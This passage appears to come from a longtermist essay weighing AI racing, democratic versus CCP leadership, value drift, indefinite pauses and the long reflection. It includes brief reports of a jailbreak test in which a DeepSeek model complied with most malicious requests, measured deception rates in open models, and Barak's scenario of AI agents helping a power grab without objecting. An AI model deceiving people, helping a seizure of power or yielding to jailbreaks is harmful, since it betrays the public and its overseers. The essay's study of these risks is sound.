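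These figures also assume that a win by the better side always turns out well. Suppose instead that such a win leads to an open process 70 percent of the time and otherwise to rule by a small group, which is valued at 0.2. If the rival would otherwise win, the acceptable risk in the middle row then falls from 12.5 percent to about 6.9 percent. If the chance of an open process is only 40 percent, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.6 percent.

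In an example from the section on racing, a country could accept an 8.8 percent risk from its own AI. The same multiplication lowers that figure. With a 25 percent chance of permanent dominance, the expected loss of value under a rival that keeps control of its AI falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, and the acceptable risk falls to 6.7 percent. Most of that 6.7 percent comes from the danger that the rival loses control of its AI, which has little to do with the rival's values.

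Even a small chance of shaping the future for the better may be worth a lot. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10 percent of what it could. Raising that 10 percent to 12.5 would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival. Whoever reached advanced AI first might achieve this by creating an open process, but an agreement between the leading powers might also achieve it. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share power and wealth after superintelligence, because having 80 percent of vast resources is better than an 80 percent chance of having all of them. A longtermist who values resources strictly in proportion to their amount would value the two equally, but would still prefer the agreement if it made a dangerous race unnecessary.

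## The case for democracies getting there first

Racing to be first makes sense only if it matters who wins. Most people who defend a race want the United States and its democratic allies to stay ahead of China, which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules without free elections. A longtermist has to ask how well people would live under each side's leadership, whether each could find and correct its moral mistakes, and how carefully each would handle dangerous AI.

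### Aschenbrenner and Amodei on a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner's main fear in *Situational Awareness* is that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent by giving the ruler a robot army that obeys perfectly and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty.

Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a society that can experiment and correct its errors. He doesn't base his case on American values being better. The argument appeals to longtermists because they can want people to keep looking for the best future without knowing what it would contain.

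Like Amodei, he wants a lead long enough that part of it can be used for safety work, and he doubts that a treaty could replace it. Arms control was stable in the 1980s, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could break a treaty with a secret crash programme and win. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

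Amodei has made a similar case since 2024. According to Daily Maverick (2024), he argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI's benefits would come to nothing unless democracies prevailed, and he wanted AI to help give the West an unbreachable defence. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) also urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage.

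In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against an autocracy's drones, hacking and propaganda. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

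The June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend each other, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression at home. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

The strongest version of this case relies on slowing autocracies down rather than on democracies moving as fast as possible. Amodei wants chip controls to delay autocracies by a few years so that democracies can use the extra time to build AI more carefully. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12- to 24-month lead and predicts that talks with China on safety would go better from that position. Democracies would have a case for accepting the extra risk of hurrying only if chip controls failed to secure such a lead.

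Amodei and Aschenbrenner differ over what should happen to the losing side. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave the CCP in power at home, perhaps permanently, with about a sixth of humanity under its rule. Amodei worries about a world divided into autocratic spheres whose people could not overthrow their rulers. He suggests that people may no longer be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. His position takes the interests of people in China more seriously, but it gives the CCP a stronger reason to race, because the party would expect to lose everything by coming second.

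### How well people would live

Some longtermists who want the United States to win the AI race still expect average welfare in a future dominated by the CCP to be fairly high. They point out that today's persecuted minorities, such as the Uyghurs, would be a tiny share of a civilisation of trillions, though one reason might be that the regime had forcibly assimilated them. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police what people say. Advanced AI might help central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to mass famine.

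This is a utilitarian calculation, and the result looks much worse to anyone who values liberty or cultural diversity for its own sake. The prediction about free speech is also doubtful, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect people to live better under markets and democracy. One is that much of the information an economy needs is in people's heads, and they reveal it only by choosing among real products at real prices. A planner with more computing power can process more information but still lacks what these choices reveal.

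Their other reason is that elected leaders have to benefit more people to stay in office. A ruler who depends on a few supporters can buy their loyalty with money and privileges. An elected leader needs about half the voters, and the cheapest way to win that many is to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and education. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future. But a dictator with an obedient robot army would need no human supporters, and an elected leader with one might stop needing voters.

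Some people expect China to share the wealth from AI more fairly than the United States would. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 debate on LessWrong, one commenter argued that American growth has mostly enriched the already wealthy for fifty years and that AI would continue this. Another replied that President Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers investing in industry to helping consumers. American voters could demand a different economic system within a few years if AI took their jobs.

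A small chance of extreme suffering could matter more than average welfare, and a government that believed in eternal punishment might use advanced AI to inflict it. In a survey of more than 1,000 people, about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 percent of American ones consistently endorsed statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". This weakens one worry about an American-led future, which is that belief in hell is more common in the West. The gap between the countries is uncertain, because the researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the original sample of nearly 3,000, mainly for careless or inconsistent answers. The survey also asked ordinary people, whose views may have little influence on a dictatorship. If the chance of a government creating such punishments matched these percentages, it would be roughly a third lower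 under an American lead than under a Chinese one.

### Finding and correcting moral mistakes

The longtermists who expect fairly high welfare under the CCP still think its rule would lose most of the future's potential value. They expect the best futures to require moral discoveries that would look strange today, for example about how to treat digital minds, and they doubt that a few party leaders would make such discoveries or let others make them. Without them, even a comfortable civilisation spread across many galaxies could fall far short of what was possible.

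Their evidence is that concern for women, minorities, animals and future people has mostly grown in the West and spread from there. They blame China's political system and not its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become a liberal democracy. This evidence is suggestive at best. Western countries also have factory farms on a vast scale, and a few centuries of moral change in unusually rich countries may say little about the next million years. (The next section considers how values might change during a long delay.)

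Goldstein and Salib argue that a democracy can improve even if its voters don't know which policy is best. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, and the losers accept the result because they may win next time. The ability to remove a failing government becomes more valuable when the future is harder to predict and when a dictator might live for centuries. In a democracy, groups with different values also have to argue and compromise to get anything done.

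The paper is partly a reply to longtermists who look for new institutions to guide humanity to an excellent future. In its example, a small group of well-meaning people could try to seize power, with a 20 percent chance of success. Success would lead to a future worth 50 percent of the best possible, so the attempt has an expected value of 10 percent. Keeping markets and democracy would reliably produce 45 percent. The numbers are invented, and with a 95 percent chance of success, the attempt would have an expected value of 47.5 percent and be the better choice. The example therefore depends on the reasonable assumption that such seizures usually go wrong.

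Goldstein and Salib also doubt Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's lock-in argument because it assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights are designed to prevent one.

Their paper is thus a better defence of democracy than of a race for dominance. A coalition with a decisive advantage would be the kind of institution they think liberal societies exist to prevent, because only its own citizens could vote its leaders out. Amodei hopes that every country will eventually join, but this would solve the problem only if the coalition kept admitting members after it no longer needed them.

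Democracies also need time to correct mistakes. If the dangerous period lasted 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the chance that it included an American presidential election would be only three in eight. A government could make a permanent mistake before voters could object. The ability to correct errors, Aschenbrenner's main reason for preferring democracy, is therefore more valuable if AI arrives slowly.

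Democracies would also have to change their voting rules, because anyone able to create AI voters cheaply could win elections by buying computing power. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AIs' share of votes, or denying the vote to AIs that merely follow their owners' wishes.

### Which side would be more careful

Published evidence on safety mostly favours the United States. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test measured how readily a model helps criminals, which is weaker evidence of whether its developer could control a superintelligence.

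Some contributors to the LessWrong debate thought China had far fewer people working on controlling very capable AI, and no clear equivalents of the American and British safety institutes. They also expected a country with censored media to hide accidents. Another cited a 2024 report on AI safety in China as evidence that people there debate the subject too, sometimes including the risk of human extinction, though less prominently than in the United States.

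An opposing argument from 2026 is that the CCP's determination to keep power could make it more careful. A party that tolerates no rival has strong reason to fear AI that nobody can control. The CCP also supervises companies closely already, so it might stop a dangerous project while an American government was still reluctant to interfere with private business.

China's behaviour gives this some support. Its government turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted a ban on selling them, and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with perhaps $56 billion of government spending, China's total was less than a quarter of American private investment.

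But a government that wants to build its own chip industry and thinks it has plenty of time would probably also turn down chips. The party may want powerful AI too, because AI could enforce loyalty better than human officials. Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl. A worried Chinese engineer might have to rely on a private warning reaching the right person, whereas an American could go to the press.

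Fear of losing power gives the Chinese Communist Party a reason to stop AI that disobeys it. That fear doesn't protect against the danger that concerns Aschenbrenner and Amodei, which is AI that obeys the party perfectly.

Some also suspect that training Chinese models to censor political topics teaches them to deceive. There is little evidence for this so far. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 percent, while two OpenAI models had rates of 47 and 59 percent.

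Because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be too narrow to allow much of a slowdown. However, if the Chinese state took over the country's AI projects, it could at least stop them from racing each other.

### Who would hold the power in a democracy

Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup at home also applies to this argument. If the president, agency or company controlling the winning AI used it to seize power, the democracy would become a dictatorship, which is the outcome that winning was supposed to prevent.

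Amodei takes this danger seriously. He ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power: the CCP first, then democracies that are strong in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including by implication his own. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

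Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, explains in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) how AI could weaken the checks on a government. If a president wants the tax authorities to investigate political opponents, some of the staff needed to do it might refuse, resign or tell a journalist, but AI agents might do none of these. Courts and legislatures have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to keep up with it.

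One response is to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Barak thinks relying on this would fail, because a model working inside a secret facility can't easily tell whether an order is part of a coup, and because armed forces will demand systems that follow predictable rules. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and the public strong AI of their own. An AI auditor could read every document a government produced, and the operators could then erase its memory, so showing it secrets would be safer than showing them to a person.

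A more radical idea is to build AI that isn't fully obedient to any operator and resists being taken over by one. This would protect against the current president and every later one. But such a system would need goals of its own, and a mistake in those goals could cause the loss of control that alignment research tries to prevent.

Amodei proposed legal safeguards in June 2026. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and governments could not use them domestically. Agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying people's data from companies. Anyone facing government action would have a right to advice from an AI as capable as the one the government was using against them.

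Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about threats from companies. They argue that if one company owned all the AI, most voters would gain by taxing it heavily or taking it over, and politicians would want their votes. That is plausible while the government can still enforce its laws against the company and voters can still remove the government. The argument is less reassuring about a president who already controls the AI.

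A critic in Current Affairs thinks Amodei's division between good democracies and bad autocracies is far too simple. The critic objects that Amodei is refining a terrible power and handing it to the American military under President Trump, whom the critic calls an imperialist. Barak shares the concern about power at home but wants democracies to keep their edge, because he thinks a world dominated by China's present regime would not be free. Safeguards against a coup at home also make a democratic lead more valuable, so preventing a coup and keeping the lead often support each other. The two aims conflict if the race becomes an excuse for secrecy or for giving the executive more power.

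### Objections to the coalition

Amodei called the proposed alliance an "entente". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark says Amodei's strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. He means this to persuade even people who greatly prefer an American-led future. His claim would hold if nobody could control superintelligence, but it might not if control were merely difficult.

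In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that AI accidents and engineered diseases would cross the coalition's borders. Inspectors have to work where the dangers are, including in rival countries, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan would give a body with wider membership, working with the United Nations, the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. He concedes that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections for biological weapons after a decade of negotiations.

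Ryan and Aschenbrenner both appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections included rivals as well as allies. Aschenbrenner concludes that American military power made the system possible. The timing favours Ryan, since the American proposal for international control failed in 1946, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and countries signed the treaty in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals. This is only one case, but it counts against expecting a rival to accept an offer because it has fallen behind.

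### How much extra risk a lead could justify

Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe whoever leads, and that hurrying would guarantee that democracies lead but raise this risk. The table shows the largest increase in risk worth accepting, in percentage points, if a future determined by the CCP would be worth 50 or 90 percent as much as one determined by a democracy. Each row adds an assumption to those above it or replaces one of them.

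| Assumption | CCP future worth 50% | CCP future worth 90% |
|---|---|---|
| China would otherwise be certain to lead, and the leader fixes the future's values | 40 | 8 |
| China would otherwise have only a 20% chance of leading | 8 | 1.6 |
| The leader has only a 25% chance of fixing the future's values | 2 | 0.4 |
| If a democracy fixes them, there is a 30% chance that it has become a dictatorship as bad as the CCP | 1.5 | 0.3 |
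| The risk of catastrophe is 30% if China leads | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The 25 percent chance of permanence is the middle figure from the previous section. If nobody fixes the future's values, the calculation counts the future as equally good no matter who led.

The first row shows why people who expect a decisive race accept such large risks. If China would otherwise be certain to win and keep control forever, and its future would be worth half as much, hurrying to prevent that would break even if it raised the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 60 percent. The acceptable increase falls from 40 points to 8 if China's chance of winning is 20 percent, and to about 4 if hurrying cuts that chance to 10 percent instead of eliminating it.

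In the last row, 2 points of the acceptable increase come from the assumption that China would be less careful. Those points make up most of the increase in both columns, and nearly all of it if a CCP-led future would be worth 90 percent as much. The estimate of how careful China would be therefore matters more than the estimate of how good a CCP-led future would be. If the CCP's fear of losing power made it more careful, so that the risk under its lead was 10 percent, democracies should accept no extra risk to stay ahead, even in the 50 percent column.

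## Whether values after a long delay would be worse than today's

A pause that every developer kept would still affect who is in charge when AI arrives. Elections, coups and economic growth would go on shifting power, and new generations would grow up with different moral views. Value drift is change over time in the values that guide a society, for better or worse. An argument for speed treats it as a danger:

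1. Today's values and today's balance of power are unusually good by historical standards.
2. Unusually good conditions tend to fade.
3. AI may fix whatever values and powers prevail when it arrives.
4. Waiting is therefore a gamble with poor odds.

Matthew Barnett made a related point in the 2023 debate about pausing AI. The view that even very long delays would lose little value assumes that a civilisation that starts expanding after the delay would be as valuable as one that starts now. Barnett replied that if thousands of years of cultural change would not reduce the future's value, it is hard to see why small errors in an AI's values should ruin it. If human values are fragile, things other than AI can probably damage them too.

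The claims about how good the present is and how long that will last depend on history.

### Whether moral progress was luck

MacAskill's main example in his book *What We Owe the Future* is the abolition of slavery. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) retells its history in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. For most of the eighteenth century, the few Britons who thought about the slave trade assumed it could not be changed. In the late 1780s, a small group in London began a campaign against it, and within a few years petitions, pamphlets and a boycott of slave-grown sugar had spread across the country. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

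The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Research in the 1970s refuted the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century. Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, points instead to the American Revolution. He argues that its language of freedom made slavery a political issue, and that losing the American colonies led Britons to ask what their empire was for. Evangelicals and Quakers then found that opposing slavery also helped their own causes.

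Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely", given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. He knows of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that simply decided to stop. He also says nobody can prove or disprove that abolition was unlikely.

Slavery existed in Greece, Rome, the Islamic world and much of Asia, yet no lasting movement against it arose before the British one. 80,000 Hours takes this as a big clue that abolition was not inevitable. MacAskill is less sure, because abolition spread across the world in a single wave and left no independent cases to compare. Abolition might resemble electricity, which almost any society would adopt once someone thought of it, or neckties, which became nearly universal by accident. A single wave is weak evidence either way, because even if abolition was bound to happen, the first success would have ended slavery where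 a second movement might have begun.

Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral campaigners with ending slavery and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. If those did much to end it, then the balance of power matters at least as much as moral opinion, and good values could lose to bad ones whose supporters had better armies.

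This history supports the claim that today's values are unusually good, but gives much less support to the claim that they will fade, because a change that began by luck can still last. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union brought back forced labour on a vast scale, so relapse is possible. But neither regime survived, and every country has now abolished slavery in law.

The same history can support waiting. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s, campaigned against it for years while people around him mocked him. If progress depends on rare moments and stubborn individuals, people today are probably making some serious moral errors that nobody has yet campaigned against successfully. MacAskill suggests factory farming is one practice that many people sense is wrong but ignore. Waiting would leave time to correct such errors.

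### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson gives a more general reason to expect values to drift. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a conversation about his essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, he starts by observing that people discover in old age that even their culture's deepest values seem to have changed during their lives.

Hanson compares cultures to species. A species stays well adapted if it has many variants, if selection removes the bad ones, and if its surroundings change slowly. He thinks modern culture has lost all three protections:

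- The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so conditions change fast.
- Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single elite culture that spans the world.
- Peace, health and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die out.

Meanwhile, activists push through big changes for reasons that have little to do with whether a culture can sustain itself. The main remaining check is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to work. Hanson thinks that if current trends continued, the world's population and economy would peak and then shrink, and innovation would slow to a halt. He admits that this projection is naive but considers it more likely than any other specific scenario.

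Some of Hanson's readers reply that selection among ideas works much faster than selection through births, because ideas spread from one mind to another. For example, people stopped supporting slavery without dying out. Others think the internet is creating new subcultures faster than the old ones disappear, or expect AI to keep innovation going after the population peaks.

A bigger problem for the argument is that by decline Hanson means a culture's failure to sustain itself, and a culture that fails in this way might still treat people better than the one it replaced. The activists he blames for drift presumably include abolitionists such as Lay, the kind of people MacAskill regards as the source of moral progress. So Hanson's account is a reason to expect large, unplanned changes in values, but it doesn't show that the new values will be morally worse. The problem he describes also develops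 over generations, so it matters far more for a delay of two centuries than for one of two years.

### Two decades of democratic decline

The data on who holds power is better. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with the rule of law and checks on the executive. The report comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of experts. The size of the measured decline in democracy depends on how the average weights each country.

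| Weighting | Peak | Fall by 2025 | 2025 level compared with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The last row is the most relevant to AI, because large economies have the money and chips to build it. The United States, which leads in AI, lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years, and its index fell back to its 1965 level. The score for how well its legislature constrains the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in over a century. The scores for elections held steady.

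Some of the more dramatic figures depend on a few large countries. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, but India accounts for 1.4 billion of that drop. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem's previous report put the share of people living in liberal democracies at just under 12 percent. The new figure is 7 percent, and most of the difference is due to the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

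Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, also finds a decline. Richter (2026), in *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*, reports that 2025 was the twentieth year in a row in which more countries declined than improved, with 54 declining and 35 improving that year. Yet the share of countries it rates as free has stayed at around 45 percent since 2005.

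These figures show that good political conditions can fade within twenty years. But the population-weighted index rose between 1978 and 2003 by about as much as it has fallen since, so someone deciding in 1978 would have gained by waiting until 2003. Nord and colleagues also find that 70 percent of the autocracies that start to democratise succeed, so recovery is possible.

The decline also weakens the claim that now is a good time for AI to arrive. Hurrying would lock in the conditions of 2026, which are well below the peak. Someone alarmed by the data could want AI to arrive before conditions get worse or after they improve. In the United States, checks on the presidency are now unusually weak, which favours waiting if unusual conditions tend to fade.

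### Delays of two, twenty and two hundred years

A society's values hardly change in two years, but its government may. A two-year pause that began at the end of 2026 would end between the American presidential election of November 2028 and the inauguration the following January. Changing the length of the pause by a few months could therefore matter more than any drift in values.

Over twenty years, most of today's leaders would leave office, and the V-Dem index shows how far democracy can rise or fall. Over two hundred years, almost anything could change. In 1826, for example, Britain had banned the slave trade but still allowed slavery in its colonies.

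A model with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. In the model, AI arriving today would lead to a future worth 60 percent of the best possible, and AI arriving under historically average conditions would lead to one worth 40 percent. Today's 20-point advantage halves every 50 years. This is slightly slower than the decline in the population-weighted democracy index, which would halve in about 43 years if its fall since 2003 continued. The risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, as in the example in the opening section. The model leaves out other dangers. If AI doesn't lock in anyone's values, the future is worth 60 percent whenever AI arrives.

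| Delay | Share of today's advantage lost | Risk from AI | Expected value if AI is certain to fix values | Expected value if the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 years | 3% | 16.2% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| 20 years | 24% | 2.4% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| 200 years | 94% | Almost 0% | 41.3% | 55.3% |

In this model, drift is a good reason not to wait for centuries but a weak reason to reject a short pause. The best delay is about 16 years if AI is certain to lock in values and about 31 years if the chance of lock-in is 25 percent. Waiting 200 years is worse than not waiting only if that chance is above 64 percent.

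The result depends on safety research making steady progress. If AI is certain to lock in values and research removes less than about 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, even the first year of delay does more harm than good. The model also assumes that today's conditions are better than average and can only get worse. If values were as likely to improve as to decline, the loss in the second column would disappear.

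### Pauses that do not end

People who ask for a two-year delay might get one that lasts two hundred years. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, under restrictions with no fixed end date.

Some moratoria have ended quickly, such as biologists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, a method of combining genes from different organisms. Others have become more permanent. A halt to above-ground nuclear tests in 1958 led to a treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

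Barnett expects an AI pause to continue by default. If companies must prove that a system is safe, they may never succeed, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. A longer pause is also more frightening to lift because of overhang. Bostrom adds that whoever is in charge when the restart date comes may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and their successors may feel the same.

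A long pause would also be hard to enforce. Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which persist despite international efforts because a country gains by not cooperating. The gains from building advanced AI would be much larger. He also expects the cost of breaking the rules to keep falling. If computing power keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate, a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade. In computer vision, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would offset an elevenfold price rise in less than three years.

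To stop this, the authorities would have to police chip production, small experiments and the publication of ideas. Barnett concludes that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Such a state could damage people's values even after it ended. He points out that former East Germans vote differently from former West Germans decades after reunification.

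A critic in the discussion replied that governments would almost certainly end a pause before they accepted that much control. This would make both a police state and a long pause less likely, and Barnett thinks either a police state or an early end to the pause counts against campaigning for a long one. His estimate may exaggerate how fast costs would fall, since a ban that closed chip factories and research laboratories would slow the progress he extrapolates. David Manheim argued that permanent rules need not prohibit everything, because regulators could permit particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe.

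The size of the authority depends on the length of the pause. In the first two years, inspectors might have to watch only a limited number of very large data centres. After twenty years, they might have to watch many smaller ones, and after two hundred, perhaps every computer. Barnett himself was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

### Whether time would improve people's values

Some longtermists have wanted humanity to take a very long time over its biggest decisions, an idea called the long reflection. The Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, defined it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars (cited in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once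 suggested a million years.

The idea of a long reflection assumes that time helps, but it doesn't necessarily support delaying AI. MacAskill imagined the reflection happening once existential risk was close to zero and people had "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". Aligned AI could help bring about both conditions. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues instead that humans are not ready to build powerful AI at all, because they lack a workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. According to the essay, fixing these flaws would probably take a long time and might fail.

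Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects that a society can't stop changing while it reflects. Ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Only something like a world government could prevent such changes for centuries, and living under it would change people's values too. They would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever.

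*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that thinking would get worse if growth stopped. In a growing economy, people can get richer by producing things that others want. Without growth, one person gains only if another loses, so people put their effort into politics. Moral arguments help in that contest, but people who use them this way start from the conclusion that their own side deserves more. In war and commerce, people also suffer for holding some false beliefs. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable or because they stigmatise anyone who disagrees. The essay's example is Japan, which closed itself off for more than two centuries and, as far as the author knows, made no great advance in that time.

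This is a serious objection to a long reflection that bans economic growth, but a pause in AI would leave most of the economy free to grow. The pause would forgo the extra growth that advanced AI might bring, but people would keep competing and trading as they do now. The objection becomes relevant if the pause lasts so long that other sources of growth run out, or if the authority enforcing it starts to restrict technology in general.

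The passage of time may also improve values. In his essay on lock-in for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on the old dying and the young forming their own views, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. Once people can design their successors' preferences, they may lose this source of progress. Delaying AI would preserve it for longer. Whether a new generation improves on the last probably depends on its being able to hear and debate different views, and therefore on the political freedoms that V-Dem measures.

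### What "worse" means

The argument for speed is strongest if "worse" means further from the values people hold today, because almost any large change in values is then a loss. But by the same reasoning, slaveholders in 1750 should have made slavery permanent before the abolitionists got started. Few people today wish they had, and today's values may look just as mistaken to later generations.

If "worse" means further from an independent moral standard, the harm from random drift depends on how close today's values are to that standard. Suppose today's values are 10 units away from it, and a century of drift moves them 3 units in a random direction. Judged by today's values, society ends up 3 units from the ideal. Judged by the independent standard, the distance grows only to about 10.4 units, because values can vary in so many ways that a random change is nearly always sideways. But if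 today's values are just 1 unit away, the same drift increases the distance to about 3.2. So the fear of random drift makes most sense for someone who thinks today's values are already nearly right.

MacAskill doesn't think values would be worse after a long delay. He hopes for much more moral progress and says that committing today to one vision of the future would be a great mistake. On that view, making today's values permanent could be a poor choice even if they are the best in history.

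He adds that people who don't believe in independent moral facts can take the "correct" view to mean whatever they would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. On this reading, delay helps if people change their minds because of arguments or experience, and harms if they do so because of propaganda or fear. So a free society can expect to gain from time, while a dictatorship may not. This also makes the decline in freedom of expression especially worrying. Nord and colleagues found that freedom of expression was getting worse in 44 countries in 2025, up from 7 in 2005.

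### Why uncertainty need not cancel out

Even if values are as likely to improve as to get worse, drift is a reason either to hurry or to wait unless AI locks in good and bad values equally often.

Suppose that locking in today's values would lead to a future worth 50. After a delay, values are equally likely to have improved, making the locked-in future worth 70, or worsened, making it worth 30. If AI locks in whatever values people hold at the time, the average is still 50. Now suppose that a society can use advanced AI without locking in any values, and that values that are not locked in eventually return to a level that would make the future worth 50.

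| Which societies lock in their values | If values improved | If values worsened | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Only those with better values | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Only those with worse values | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Delay has some value in the second row, because society keeps the good changes and can recover from the bad ones, but it does harm in the third row. There is good reason to fear the third row, because people who are sure of themselves may be quicker to lock in their values than people who think they could be wrong. MacAskill gives historical examples of rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars in southern France killed about 200,000 people. He also notes that refusing to lock in good values can look reckless, because fascists might take over later.

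A society could make the second row more likely by requiring broad agreement among people with different moral views before anyone made a permanent choice. A rule that is too strict would lead to the last row, which is close to Hanson's fear of a reflection that never ends. The table also assumes that values recover if nobody locks them in. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls MacAskill's claim that societies start out malleable and later become rigid contentious. If societies can become rigid without deliberate lock-in, a change for the worse during a delay could last.

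If lock-in can be avoided, when AI arrives matters less, but today's governments might still be more willing than later ones to leave the future open. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that today's governments would leave it open, and a 50 percent chance that governments in twenty years would. If an open future is worth 50 and a badly locked-in one 30, the delay lowers the expected value of a successful transition from 42 to 40. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI from 20 percent to less than 16 percent.

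## State risk and transition risk

While humanity waits for safer AI, it remains exposed to other dangers that could destroy it, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. An aligned superintelligence might end many of these dangers, so each year of delay could add a year of exposure to them.

A state risk is danger that accumulates with the time spent in some condition, such as living under nuclear arsenals. A transition risk is the danger of making a change, however long one waits first. Bostrom explains the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where he calls transition risk "step risk", and Ord takes it up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020). State risk is a reason to move quickly, because leaving the dangerous condition sooner reduces exposure. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay. It is a reason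 to prepare, so waiting helps only if people use the time to make the change safer.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for heart disease. The disease is a state risk and the operation is a transition risk. A patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the longer they wait, the more likely a fatal heart attack becomes. The comparison fits individuals better than humanity as a whole, which seems to have a much milder disease and can wait longer.

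### Asteroids, nuclear weapons, pandemics and superintelligence

Asteroids are a pure state risk. If nobody can deflect them, the chance of a large impact depends only on how much time passes, so it is higher by 2030 than by 2029.

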